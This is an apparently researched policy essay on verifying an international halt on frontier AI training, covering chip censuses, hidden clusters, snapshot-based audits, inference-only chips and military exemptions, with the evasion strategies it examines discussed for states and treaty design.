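*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends that states look for hidden data centres mainly by tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. A record of who bought the chips would help to find clusters too small for a satellite to recognise.

Public records of who owns AI chips are already fairly good. Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI data, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at about 20.2 million. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.12 million are in China and 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden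 cluster.

Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of AI chips, although its researchers were looking only for big, visible sites. Governments could find out much more by demanding records. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that AI chips leave long paper trails, because businesses that buy them want the tax deductions. That is a good reason to expect companies to declare their chips, but it doesn't apply to a government hiding its own.

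*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, adds that smuggled chips may leave no formal record. States that expect a halt might also stockpile chips before it begins. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to act soon, but his concern is consistent with the figures. A cluster of 10,000 chips is only 0.05% of the world's stock, and a census that found 99% of all chips would miss about 200,000. The missed chips would probably be scattered among many owners, but a government could have gathered some of them in one place.

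New chips could be easier to track. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that prove roughly where they are by exchanging signals with servers around the world, since a signal takes longer to reach a distant server. Someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location, so manufacturers would first have to make the chips harder to tamper with. The method would do little to help find chips already hidden by their owners.

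### People who might talk

A secret data centre needs people to buy the chips, install them and write the training code, and any of them might tell someone. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include whistleblower protections. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff to work well, because inspectors have used them successfully before and they can uncover many kinds of violation.

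It is hard to estimate how soon someone would expose a secret project. Suppose that each person who knows about it has a 1% chance per year of revealing it convincingly, whatever the others do. A project with 200 such people would have an 87% chance of exposure within a year, and one with 20 people an 18% chance. If the chance per person were 0.1%, the project with 200 people would have an 18% chance. These per-person figures are illustrative, and the real ones would depend heavily on the country. An engineer in a closed military programme, under a government that punishes leaks severely, is less likely to talk than an employee of a Californian company.

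As facilities get smaller, human sources become less useful at about the same point as satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer public traces. Inspectors would therefore have the best chance of finding a large project, which would need a conspicuous building and a big staff.

### What a hidden cluster could do

The table assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, as in the earlier calculations for 16 H100s. The last column shows how long each cluster would need for a training run the size of Grok 4's.

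| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible from outside | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Very large site, difficult to conceal | 2.8 hours | 58 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like a hospital's | 12 days | 16 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 160 years |

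A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit of 10^24 FLOP in little more than a day, long before anyone was likely to notice. But GPT-4's training run was about twenty times larger than the limit, so a model trained just past it would probably be weaker than many that people already use. To match Grok 4's training run, the cluster would have to stay hidden for 19 months, and perhaps longer. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's run took 246 million chip-hours, which would be about 2.8 years on 10,000 H100s.

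GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is one of the largest recent models. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. On 10,000 of the same chips, the same training run would take at least three to five years.

A halt at 10^24 FLOP could work even if inspectors did not catch every violation within hours, as long as they found a project during the months or years it needed to become dangerous. The best argument for setting the limit so low is that it gives them this time.

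However, a violator could train a powerful existing model further, which might need much less computation than starting from scratch. *AI breakout time*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that developers already use existing models to build the next ones faster. The more capable the models are when a halt begins, the less time a violator needs to reach a dangerous level. If that is right, a halt that started with today's most capable models would leave inspectors less time than the figures for training from scratch suggest.

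### How quickly better methods shrink the task

If better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of r each year, a task that takes N chips today will fit on n chips, running for the same length of time, after

years = ln(N ÷ n) ÷ ln(r)

The November 2025 draft would leave clusters of up to 16 chips unmonitored. At a threefold improvement each year, a task that needs 10,000 chips would fit on 16 in about 5.9 years, or in 3.6 years at a sixfold improvement.

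Nobody knows which rate to expect. Barnett cites estimates that range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The next table also includes a slower rate, for the case where a halt has held back research.

| Yearly improvement | From 100,000 chips to 10,000 | From 10,000 chips to 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 5.7 years | 15.9 years |
| Threefold | 2.1 years | 5.9 years |
| Sixfold | 1.3 years | 3.6 years |
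| Sixtyfold | 7 months | 1.6 years |

The middle column shows how long a run like Astra's would take to shrink from a size that is hard to hide to the size at which satellites start to miss sites. At the threefold rate, this takes about two years. At the highest rate, a halt would hardly be worth negotiating unless it included, from the start, a way to stop research.

These rates come from a period when companies could experiment freely, with more chips every year. Progress would probably slow if a halt took away the large training runs companies use to test new ideas. But it could speed up if AI systems did more of the research. Barnett thinks algorithmic progress is almost impossible to reverse, because people can't unlearn a widely known method. He thinks limits on computation would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous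 model.

Hidden chips would also wear out and would be hard to replace under a halt. At the threefold rate, many of today's chips might no longer work by the time 16 of them could do a task that now takes 10,000. Wear would help inspectors only if states control the supply of new chips. The argument also doesn't cover consumer graphics cards, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis.

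### Training across many sites

A cheater might also divide a training run among several small data centres. Chips training the same model have to exchange large amounts of data, which is much easier inside one building than between cities. Scher and Thiergart expected new methods to let sites with about 5,000 chips each carry out a large run together. A cheater with 625 clusters of 16 chips would have as many chips as one with a single cluster of 10,000, although slow connections between the clusters would waste some of their computing power.

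Barnett, writing in August 2026, still treats it as a possible future problem that methods could improve enough for someone to train a catastrophically dangerous model on clusters that are each small enough to escape monitoring. He suggests that states could then limit the memory in an unmonitored cluster, lower the limit of 16 chips, which would mean inspecting many more people, or ask internet providers to look for unusual traffic. He doubts that looking for unusual traffic would catch a competent adversary. But a network of hundreds of sites would need more purchases and probably more staff, so human sources might be better than satellites at detecting it.

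### Getting more from a finished model

A limit on training also doesn't restrict how long people can run a model. Many recent models work through a problem in many steps before they answer, and they often do better with more time. Barnett thinks governments would have to monitor inference too if this made models dangerous. But if running models this way took a great many chips, only large clusters could do it, and inspectors would already be watching those.

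Enforcement is harder if a model is dangerous as soon as someone runs it. Training such a model might take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a few chips could then run it. The parameters of the best openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and no state could prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Inspectors therefore have to find the project before training ends, because afterwards the file and the chips needed to run it could be almost anywhere.

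### Time to respond

Even if inspectors find a secret project, other states need time to respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how this time might change during a pause. He imagines two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes about 11% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first, but this share falls as the follower catches up. If the leader stops, a follower that continues at full speed therefore needs 12 months to catch up, rather than six.

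Both countries keep installing computers during the pause. Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months, which would double their capacity for research every year. A follower that started cheating two years into the pause would need only 5.7 months to catch up.

The less time a country has to respond, the more it must spend on monitoring to deter its rival. In Gan's example, monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth once the response time falls below 6.9 months, which happens about 19 months into the pause. The agreement could last almost 32 months if monitoring cost half as much, but the countries would have no reason to sign if it cost twice as much. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start of the pause.

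Gan chose these values to illustrate the model, not as estimates for real countries. They also describe a country that races at full speed, and a project on a small hidden cluster would be slower. His qualitative result, that a pause becomes harder to keep if countries go on adding chips that can train models, is more useful than his dates. States that want a pause to last should therefore limit chip production as well as training.

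### Whether states could stop the research

States could also try to slow improvements in training methods. The November 2025 draft would ban some research on these methods and let officials interview researchers. Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would need such restrictions.

Monitoring researchers may be practical because relatively few people can advance frontier AI. If there are only a few thousand of them, officials could probably keep in touch with them all, and governments already vet far more people for access to secrets. A state that recruited top researchers into a secret programme might also find it hard to hide their disappearance from public life.

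Watching known researchers is not enough to stop new ideas, because students can learn the field and someone can try out a new method on a small, permitted cluster. Some researchers might also move to countries that refuse to cooperate. Researchers who work for a government would be the hardest to watch, since a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres would probably keep them away from its classified research too.

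A ban that some developers evade could still be worth having. If it cut the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, a task that needs 10,000 chips could be done on 16 chips after about 16 years, instead of six. The ban would also leave a secret project with less published work to copy. In Gan's model, copying supplies most of a follower's progress at first, so this could slow the project considerably.

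The most serious weakness of monitoring human researchers is that it will achieve much less once AI systems can do AI research on their own. Even under a halt, people could use existing models to look for better training methods. To enforce a research ban, governments would have to know what people were asking those models to do, which is far more intrusive than interviewing a few thousand specialists. This gives states another reason to begin any halt before AI systems can do this research on their own.

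### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed focusing on the chips instead, through what they call a hardwired pause. Factories would switch from making chips that can train frontier models to making inference-only chips, which run existing models well but are of no practical use for training new ones. Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers, told Nautilus that such a chip would restrict some of the operations that training requires. Manufacturers could also build it to run only models that had passed safety tests. The pause might last ten years.

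Fithian, Holliday and the economist Barry Eichengreen made the case for inference-only chips in an op-ed published in *Mint* and, in Spanish, as *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*. One kind would have the parameters of a single approved model permanently built into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but they don't sell well because developers replace their models so quickly. During a pause, the same model would stay in use for years, so the chips would be a better investment.

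Once factories were making enough inference-only chips, states would retire the older chips that can train models. The world's capacity for training would then shrink, which would deal with the growth in computing power that shortens the response time in Gan's model. Inspectors would also have less to check, since a chip that can't usefully train a model needs much less watching.

Until then, states would have to find and monitor most of the 20 million chips that already exist. The op-ed in Mint concedes that countries might not keep to the pause unless the census of chips is complete enough. Fithian doesn't think the census has to be perfect, because only a very large violation would advance the frontier. A cheater would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to persuade the world that the chips were doing something else. He adds that the whole of China has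 less AI hardware than OpenAI.

China's 1.12 million chips are about eleven times as many as Fithian's estimate for Astra, though the chips may not be equally powerful. China would therefore have enough chips to cheat, and its main obstacle would be diverting so many without anyone noticing.

Training will become easier to hide if training methods keep improving. Eichengreen and colleagues say that the pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips now would need only 10,000 in about two years and 16 in about eight. A ten-year pause would therefore require either slower research or fairly quick replacement of the old chips. The proposal looks strongest combined with a research ban, which could give states enough time to replace them.

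The design of the new chips is also unsettled. In post-training, a model learns from attempts at tasks, and an inference-only chip could still produce those attempts. A cheater would then need training chips only for the rest of the work. A chip with one model fixed in its circuits would help a cheater much less, because it couldn't run the improved versions. It would also be less useful to honest customers, who might want a different model or a correction to the one they had. Manufacturers would be under pressure to make the chips more flexible, and states would have to decide how much flexibility was safe.

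In 2024, Scher and Thiergart listed inference-only chips among the technologies that governments should start developing early. They warned that most verification methods would need years of work before anyone could use them. Fithian likewise says that the tools for checking existing chips are still in development. States that agreed to a hardwired pause tomorrow would at first have to depend on existing methods, such as sending people to count the chips and installing cameras to check that nobody moves them.

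## Whether declared data centres could be checked without exposing secrets

Inspectors who know where a data centre is still have to find out what its chips are doing. They could do this by reading everything on the machines, but few rivals would agree to expose so many secrets. Engineers are therefore looking for ways to check the computation while revealing little else.

At a known site, the owner would first declare what work the chips had done. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors then confirm that this work happened as described, that it was within the rules, and that it accounts for nearly all the computing the chips could have done. A sensible cheater would try to evade the weakest of these checks.

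A low limit is hard to verify because nearly all of the computing must be accounted for. If 1% of the work in a data centre with 100,000 H100s goes unexplained, that share could reach 10^24 FLOP, the strict threshold in the MIRI draft, in about 12 days. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to catch projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Even a small project of that kind, with 2,000 H100s running for three months, would use about sixteen times the threshold. Methods that work well against a secret rival to GPT-4 could therefore miss many violations of the draft.

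### Switching off, counting and watching

The surest way to prevent forbidden training is to cut the power. Inspectors could put an electricity meter on each server's supply to confirm that its chips are off, after checking for hidden cables and unmetered generators. They would learn nothing about the owner's work, but nobody could use the chips, so cutting the power makes most sense as a fallback for chips that inspectors can't check in any other way. The MIRI draft uses it this way.

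If the chips stay on, inspectors can at least count them and install cameras. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could start doing this at once. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses cameras designed to show whether someone has tampered with them, and checks nuclear facilities against their building plans to rule out hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same at data centres.

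AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training runs would be extremely difficult to hide from full-time, on-site inspectors who could question staff, examine the hardware and check digital records. The records matter a great deal because staff can lie and the hardware looks the same whatever it is computing.

Scher and Thiergart say that more access can often make up for technology that doesn't exist yet. An inspector who may read the code and the logs needs no special sensors, but the owner has to trust that inspector with its secrets. To reduce the risk of leaks, Baker and colleagues suggest that auditors could work on the owner's premises and send out only a few words, or only a verdict of "compliant" or "not compliant". In the most extreme version, taken from a 2025 study by Harack and co-authors at Oxford, the auditors would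 be volunteers who accept physical isolation. AI systems might one day do the job instead, because an operator can wipe an AI's memory afterwards.

### Measuring power and network traffic

Inspectors could also measure the chips from outside. A power meter shows that a chip is busy, but not how many useful operations it performs. Real workloads run at anywhere from below 1% to around 90% of a chip's maximum speed, and the power a chip draws also depends on its temperature, the precision of the numbers it processes and how often it fetches data from memory.

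Inspectors could compare how long the declared work took with how long it should have taken. Suppose an owner says that a job kept a cluster busy for ten days, and inspectors calculate that good engineers could have done it in six. The owner may have spent the other four days training a forbidden model, or may have written inefficient code. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help honest owners become more efficient, which would reduce false alarms but might give a rival useful techniques.

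Inspectors could instead run the declared job on similar chips and compare the two records of power use, since different kinds of work make a chip's power use rise and fall in different ways. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this would work against a state trying to disguise its training, unless inspectors could see the code for a while to learn the pattern each kind of work produces. A cheater might also find a way to do the declared job in fewer hours while imitating its usual pattern.

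Network taps, which copy some of the data passing between machines, would show much more, but they could also leak much more because the traffic can include parts of the model. Data passes between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second, enough to fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so a tap could keep only random samples. Traffic between individual chips is even faster, and tapping it would require redesigning proprietary hardware. If the owner encrypts the data, it has to share the key to make the samples readable. Even with readable samples, nobody yet knows how to prove that a cluster ran only the declared work.

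### Limits on the links between chips

Inspectors could make training impractical instead of trying to recognise it. Chips that train a model together have to keep exchanging adjustments to the whole model, whereas a chip that answers questions mainly sends out text. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. They think operators could do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not need to see any code.

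This restriction could make training very slow while leaving enough capacity for text. If a model has 100 billion parameters and each adjustment takes two bytes, one full exchange is 200 gigabytes. A link that carries one megabyte a second could transmit around 200,000 words of text every second, but would need more than two days for a single exchange, and a training run involves thousands of exchanges or more. Developers could compress the adjustments or exchange them less often, so the limit would have to be set well below what this calculation suggests.

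But the limit does not restrict training inside a group. At the speeds assumed earlier, a group of 128 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in three months. A group of 16 would take two years, though large models may not run well on so few chips. Link limits are better suited to preventing training runs on the scale of today's frontier than to enforcing the much lower threshold in the MIRI draft.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* argues that training would hardly slow at all without three further measures, none of which is reliable yet:

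- proof that the chips' processors and memory are occupied with declared work
- frequent wipes of the chips' memory, so that a half-trained model can't stay there
- very accurate recomputation of the chips' outputs, to show that they came from the declared model

Baker and colleagues describe how proof of memory might work. An inspector's device would fill most of a cluster's memory with known data, leaving little space for anything else, and then check that the cluster could return the data. Even if all three measures worked, they might not hold back a developer whose AI could quickly invent training methods that work within the restrictions.

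### Rerunning a sample of the work

Much of the research on checking training goes back to a scheme by Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out to let inspectors verify a training run without seeing the model or the data. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, software built into each chip briefly pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The owner keeps the copy, called a snapshot. The chip records a hash, a short code calculated from the snapshot that would change if anyone altered it.
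2. The owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data in order, the settings and saved versions of the whole model along the way. It gives the inspectors only hashes of this record.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of all the owner's chips. They check the serial numbers, read the hashes and look for signs of tampering. If the owner doesn't want them in the building, it can send the chips to a neutral site.
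4. The owner loads the full record onto a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The cluster confirms that the record matches the hashes.
5. The cluster repeats a few short stretches of the training, each from one saved version to the next. If the results agree closely with the owner's, and the snapshots fit the record, inspectors accept the record as genuine. The cluster then checks whether the run broke any rules and reports the answer.

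The results have to agree closely but not exactly, because tiny irregularities in the hardware make two runs of the same training drift apart. Repeating the whole run would also take as much computation as the original.

Inspectors don't have to visit every chip. If a share f of the chips took part in forbidden training and inspectors examine s chips at random, the chance that they pick at least one of the guilty chips is

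1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of the chips are misused, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, whether the owner has 100,000 chips or a million.

The formula assumes that the register is complete, that the owner can't predict or influence which chips the inspectors choose, and that every misused chip carries evidence the inspectors will recognise. If only half do, the chance of detection falls to 78%. Shavit's own formula allows for chips that happen not to have taken a snapshot and for a cheater who uses as few chips as possible. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 32 H100s working at full speed for a year, which is 0.03% of a fleet of 100,000.

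The table shows how many inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching such a slow run within a month of its end. Shavit calculated the figures for the two larger runs, and those in the first row come from applying the same method to the MIRI draft's threshold.

| Size of forbidden run (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 100,000 H100s | Inspections a year, 10 million H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 7,600 | 760,000 |
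| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.3 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit assumes that one inspector could check 1,000 chips a year. Monitoring 20 million H100s for runs of 10^24 FLOP would then take about 1,500 inspectors, more than five times the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Governments could afford that if they considered the limit a matter of survival. But a snapshot taken before a run crosses the limit isn't evidence of a violation, so Shavit's scheme only guarantees detection of runs that reach twice the limit. To catch smaller violations, regulators would have to set a lower threshold and inspect more chips.

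Forgery is a bigger problem than the number of inspectors. An owner who has trained a forbidden model might invent a harmless training record that seems to lead to the same snapshots. Shavit's scheme would make this harder by requiring every run to start from random numbers that inspectors can reproduce, which would stop owners from passing off one long run as several short ones. The owner would also record a hash of its data and settings before training, when it couldn't yet know what the snapshots would contain. Later researchers added further tests, including one based on models' tendency to memorise their most recent training data. Inspectors can check whether a snapshot has memorised the data that the record lists just before it.

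These tests catch the forgeries that researchers have thought of, but nobody has proved that they would catch every forgery. Other researchers have already fooled the method that inspired Shavit's scheme. A state might spend more computing power on a forgery than on the training it wanted to hide. Until inspectors can reliably recognise other kinds of work, such as climate modelling, Shavit would also exempt some chips from the snapshots, and the owner could use those chips to cheat.

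### Six layers

Because every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues propose combining several. They describe six "layers", each of which could in principle detect any large violation even if the other five failed.

| Layer | What it could catch | What it could expose | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Undeclared or misdescribed computation, in the greatest detail | Models, data and code, if someone hacks the chip | Much stronger security, and perhaps new chips |
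| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | Parts of models and customers' data | A way to analyse the traffic, and redesigned hardware for the best version |
| Power and other sensors, with rerunning | Missing chip time and results nobody can reproduce | Little from meters alone, but rerunning needs the model and data | Sensors, trusted clusters and better tests for forgery |
| Whistleblower programmes | Anything staff know about | Trade secrets unrelated to the violation | Safe ways to report |
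| Interviews with staff | Lies and contradictions in the owner's account | Secrets that slip out under questioning | Agreed limits on the questions |
| National intelligence | Any violation, even without the owner's cooperation | Whatever spies can reach | Little, but other states can't easily check the findings |

The methods that depend on people are the cheapest and could start soonest. An owner might have to send all relevant employees on regular visits to the inspectors' office, so that nobody could identify the whistleblowers. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its Gemini models, so inspectors would have many people to talk to on a project of that size. The number could fall as AI takes over more of the engineering.

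The technical layers would cost far more. Inspectors might need a sensor or tap for every chip to get fairly precise measurements, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor for each rack of servers would be cheaper but would leave more computing unexplained. If the security built into existing chips proved inadequate, replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and replacing the world's 20 million frontier chips at the same price would cost about $600 billion.

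Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent". This is true of a power meter and an employee, but less true of the technical layers, because network taps and rerunning may both rely on the same trusted clusters. A flaw in those clusters could undermine both layers at once. The people-based layers are valuable partly because they cover this weakness. A state needs engineers to tamper with a cluster or a chip, and one of them might reveal it.

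### Mechanisms built into chips

The most detailed evidence would come from the chips. A feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software could write a signed certificate for every job, listing the model, code and data the chip used. Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither shows to the other, so inspectors could test a model without being able to copy it.

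Some of this technology exists. Nvidia, Huawei and Google have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing. The UK's AI Security Institute has used such features to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. Developers have also released a limited version of the signed certificates. These experiments show that the tools can work when the parties cooperate, but a treaty needs tools that still work when a government owns the chips, keeps them in its own building and has all the time it needs to take them apart.

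Hardware security has a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a security component that Intel had sold with a high certification. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities were found in its own and AMD's comparable technologies in 2024 alone. Manufacturers can't fix most hardware faults after sale, and they have commercial reasons to put speed before security. If the United States had to trust chips designed in China, or China had to trust American ones, inspectors would also have to look for deliberate back doors, for example by taking randomly chosen chips apart layer by layer under a microscope.

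Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about a separate security processor fitted next to the AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory and control which other chips the AI chip communicates with. A sealed case would destroy the chip if anyone tried to open it. In November 2024, they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

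Those two years are almost over, and, as Fithian noted, the tools for checking existing chips are still in development. The estimate may still have been sound, since it assumed that somebody would fund the work. Donors gave $4.1 million in 2024 for research on devices of this kind, and announced another $2 million to $10 million for chip mechanisms in 2025. These sums are small for equipment that must withstand a major power's intelligence services. Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no attention.

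Politicians have shown more interest in where chips are than in what they compute. In May 2025, members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, meant to stop smuggling. During a halt, such checks could help show that a chip had stayed in its declared facility, but inspectors would need other methods to find out whether it was training a model.

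### Telling inference from reinforcement learning

Most of these methods rely on training looking different from inference. But in reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training where a model learns from its own scored attempts at tasks, producing the attempts is ordinary inference and can take up much of the computation.

A cheater could therefore split the job, as with inference-only chips. A declared data centre would produce the attempts while appearing to serve customers, and a small hidden cluster would adjust the model. If, for illustration, the attempts took 90% of the operations, a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 10^23 on the hidden cluster, which 16 H100s could do in about 73 days. That cluster is small enough to escape monitoring under the MIRI draft.

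Rerunning the declared work would not expose the scheme, because the data centre did use the declared model to produce the declared text. The offence is what happens to the text afterwards. Limits on the links between chips don't help with the attempts either, since the links have to let text through. And the owner can't commit to the training data in advance, as Shavit would like, because the model generates the data as it learns. Shavit acknowledges this, and Baker and colleagues only suggest checking that the owner hasn't generated the data in a way that would help a forgery.

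After each round of adjustments, the cheater has to load the improved model into the declared data centre to get better attempts. Sending a one-terabyte model over a link of one megabyte a second would take more than 11 days, and snapshots would show that the chips were running a model whose parameters kept changing. The most promising check is therefore to keep a list of approved models and make sure that the chips run nothing else. The cheater could still collect attempts from an approved model and use them to train a different one in secret, but would lose much of the benefit of learning from each new version.

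An approved list is easier to enforce under a halt than under milder rules, because developers would release few new models. The list would still restrict many harmless users. Companies often adapt a model to their own needs, and each adapted version has different parameters, so inspectors would have to approve thousands of versions or ban them.

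## What a military exemption does to the rest of the agreement

Every check on a declared data centre depends on the owner letting inspectors in, and a defence ministry may refuse. An agreement could exempt armed forces in three ways:

- An exemption of use lets them go on running existing models.
- An exemption of site keeps inspectors out of military data centres, although the training limit still applies there.
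- An exemption of training lets them exceed the limit.

A government can claim one of these exemptions without the others. Protecting secrets is at most a reason for an exemption of site, while wanting better models than a rival's is a reason for an exemption of training. A plain halt on training doesn't restrict inference, so armed forces would need an exemption of use only if the agreement also limited inference or, as in the MIRI draft, required owners to switch off chips that inspectors couldn't check.

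### Exempting 1% of a million chips

Suppose a state owns one million H100-equivalents and exempts 1% of them for its armed forces. At the speeds assumed earlier, those 10,000 chips could do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations a year. That is 310 times the strict threshold of 10^24 FLOP, and enough for about fifteen training runs the size of GPT-4's.

| Exemption for 10,000 chips | Military training above the limit | What other states could find out |
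|---|---|---|
| Use | Forbidden | Which models the chips run, through inspections |
| Site | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Size and power use of the building, plus whatever spies and whistleblowers report |
| Training | Allowed | How much training takes place, through inspections |
| Site and training | Allowed | As for a site exemption, but staff have no violation to report |

A cluster of 10,000 chips is also about the smallest hidden one that outsiders could probably find. With a site exemption, inspectors might search the whole country for a secret cluster of that size while the state kept one in a building they were not allowed to enter. The search would achieve very little, because the state would have no need to hide a cluster. The exempt building would be a better place to cheat than a secret one, because the army could buy chips openly, install ordinary cooling and replace broken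 hardware, and most of the staff would have no reason to think the secrecy unusual.

A site exemption also removes a useful kind of evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that other states can treat a refusal to cooperate with inspectors as a sign of a violation, as they do with nuclear inspections. They can't draw that inference if the agreement allows the refusal.

Scher and colleagues argue that the danger of an exemption depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. If the United States has about 75% of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips, exempting 1% of its chips would leave 150,000 unmonitored, more than the 100,000 or so that Fithian thinks OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra. The same percentage would exempt about 11,000 chips in China. Scher and colleagues think that states probably don't have large secret AI facilities yet. A site exemption would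 give governments a lawful reason to build them.

Whether it is worse to exempt military training from the limit or military sites from inspection depends on what one fears. If inspectors can still enter, a rival can see how much training the army is doing and decide whether to match it, which is less alarming than a closed building. Someone who fears a superintelligence that nobody can control will find the training exemption worse, because the agreement would then permit the kind of training it was meant to prevent.

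Exempting military use of existing models would do much less harm to the agreement than exempting military training. Armed forces can do terrible things with existing models, but running those models doesn't by itself produce a more capable one. Inspectors would need to know which model was on the chips, but not what soldiers were asking it.

### When running a model turns into training it

Armed forces fine-tune commercial models on data about their own equipment, procedures and intelligence. This counts as training under the MIRI draft, but it often takes little computation. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of a word. A model with a trillion parameters could therefore be trained on a very large collection of manuals and reports, about 1.7 billion tokens or 1.25 billion words, before it reached the monitored threshold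 of 10^22 FLOP.

Most adaptation of this sort would need no exemption from the limit. An army that wanted to use more compute, up to the draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for older models, would have to show inspectors its training data. It could reasonably object to the loss of secrecy, so the remedy should change who sees the data and keep the ceiling as it is.

Reinforcement learning is harder to separate from use. An army might train a model by having it play thousands of war games or attack simulated networks, and it could split this work between a declared data centre and a hidden cluster, as any other cheater could. If producing the attempts takes 90% of the operations, as assumed earlier, a military data centre with 10,000 chips could do that part while about 1,100 hidden chips adjusted the model. Together they would match a training cluster of about 11,100 chips, but the hidden part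 would be far too small for satellites to recognise. Even with only 16 hidden chips, the army could complete a run of about 5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, five times the limit.

Exempting military use of AI models is therefore fairly safe only if inspectors can check the models on military chips against the list of approved ones, which they could do without seeing any prompts or outputs. If they can't, the exemption may in effect cover some training too. The boundary between use and training could also shift. Scher and colleagues warn that a new method that made much better use of inference or fine-tuning could endanger the agreement with little notice.

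### Nuclear fuel for submarines

Nuclear inspections offer the closest precedent for a site exemption. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most states to build nuclear weapons, but it doesn't forbid them to power submarines with nuclear reactors. (Its five recognised nuclear-weapon states have a privileged position of their own.) The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the model for inspection agreements under the treaty. Its paragraph 14 lets a state withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use:

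1. The state tells the IAEA what the activity is. It declares that the use breaks no earlier promise to keep the material for peaceful purposes, and that it won't use the material for weapons while inspections are suspended.
2. The state and the IAEA agree, as far as possible, on the period or circumstances in which inspections will not apply.
3. The state keeps the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uninspected material.
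4. Inspections resume as soon as the material returns to peaceful use.

The IAEA has to agree only to the arrangement's timing, procedures and reporting. It has no say over the military activity and no right to classified knowledge of it. The exemption is therefore limited in purpose and duration, but not in amount.

Nobody knows how well paragraph 14 works, because no state had concluded an arrangement under it by November 2026, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*. Three countries are now trying to conclude one. Australia plans to acquire eight conventionally armed, nuclear-powered submarines with British and American help, under a 2021 pact called AUKUS. According to the IAEA's *Naval nuclear propulsion* (2024), issued as separate reports on Australia and Brazil, the Australian negotiators still had to settle how inspectors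 would check the nuclear material before it entered the arrangement, how long the arrangement would last, and when normal inspections would resume. The talks were still going on in June 2026, Fox (2026) told the IAEA's Board of Governors in *Agenda item 11*, on behalf of the three AUKUS governments. By then, inspectors had visited sites in Australia and taken environmental samples.

Brazil told the IAEA in December 2021 that it wanted similar talks, and they began in May 2022 under a separate agreement that Brazil shares with Argentina. Brazil is building a prototype reactor on land, and in September 2024 the IAEA tested a way of checking the reactor's design while protecting sensitive information. A year later, Japan's representative noted that the talks had sped up (Shimizu, 2025, *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*). Brazil has plenty of time,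 since its first nuclear submarine is 13 years late and now due in 2038 (Petrov, 2026, *Brazil Nuclear Submarine Delayed to 2038 as Funding Falls Short*).

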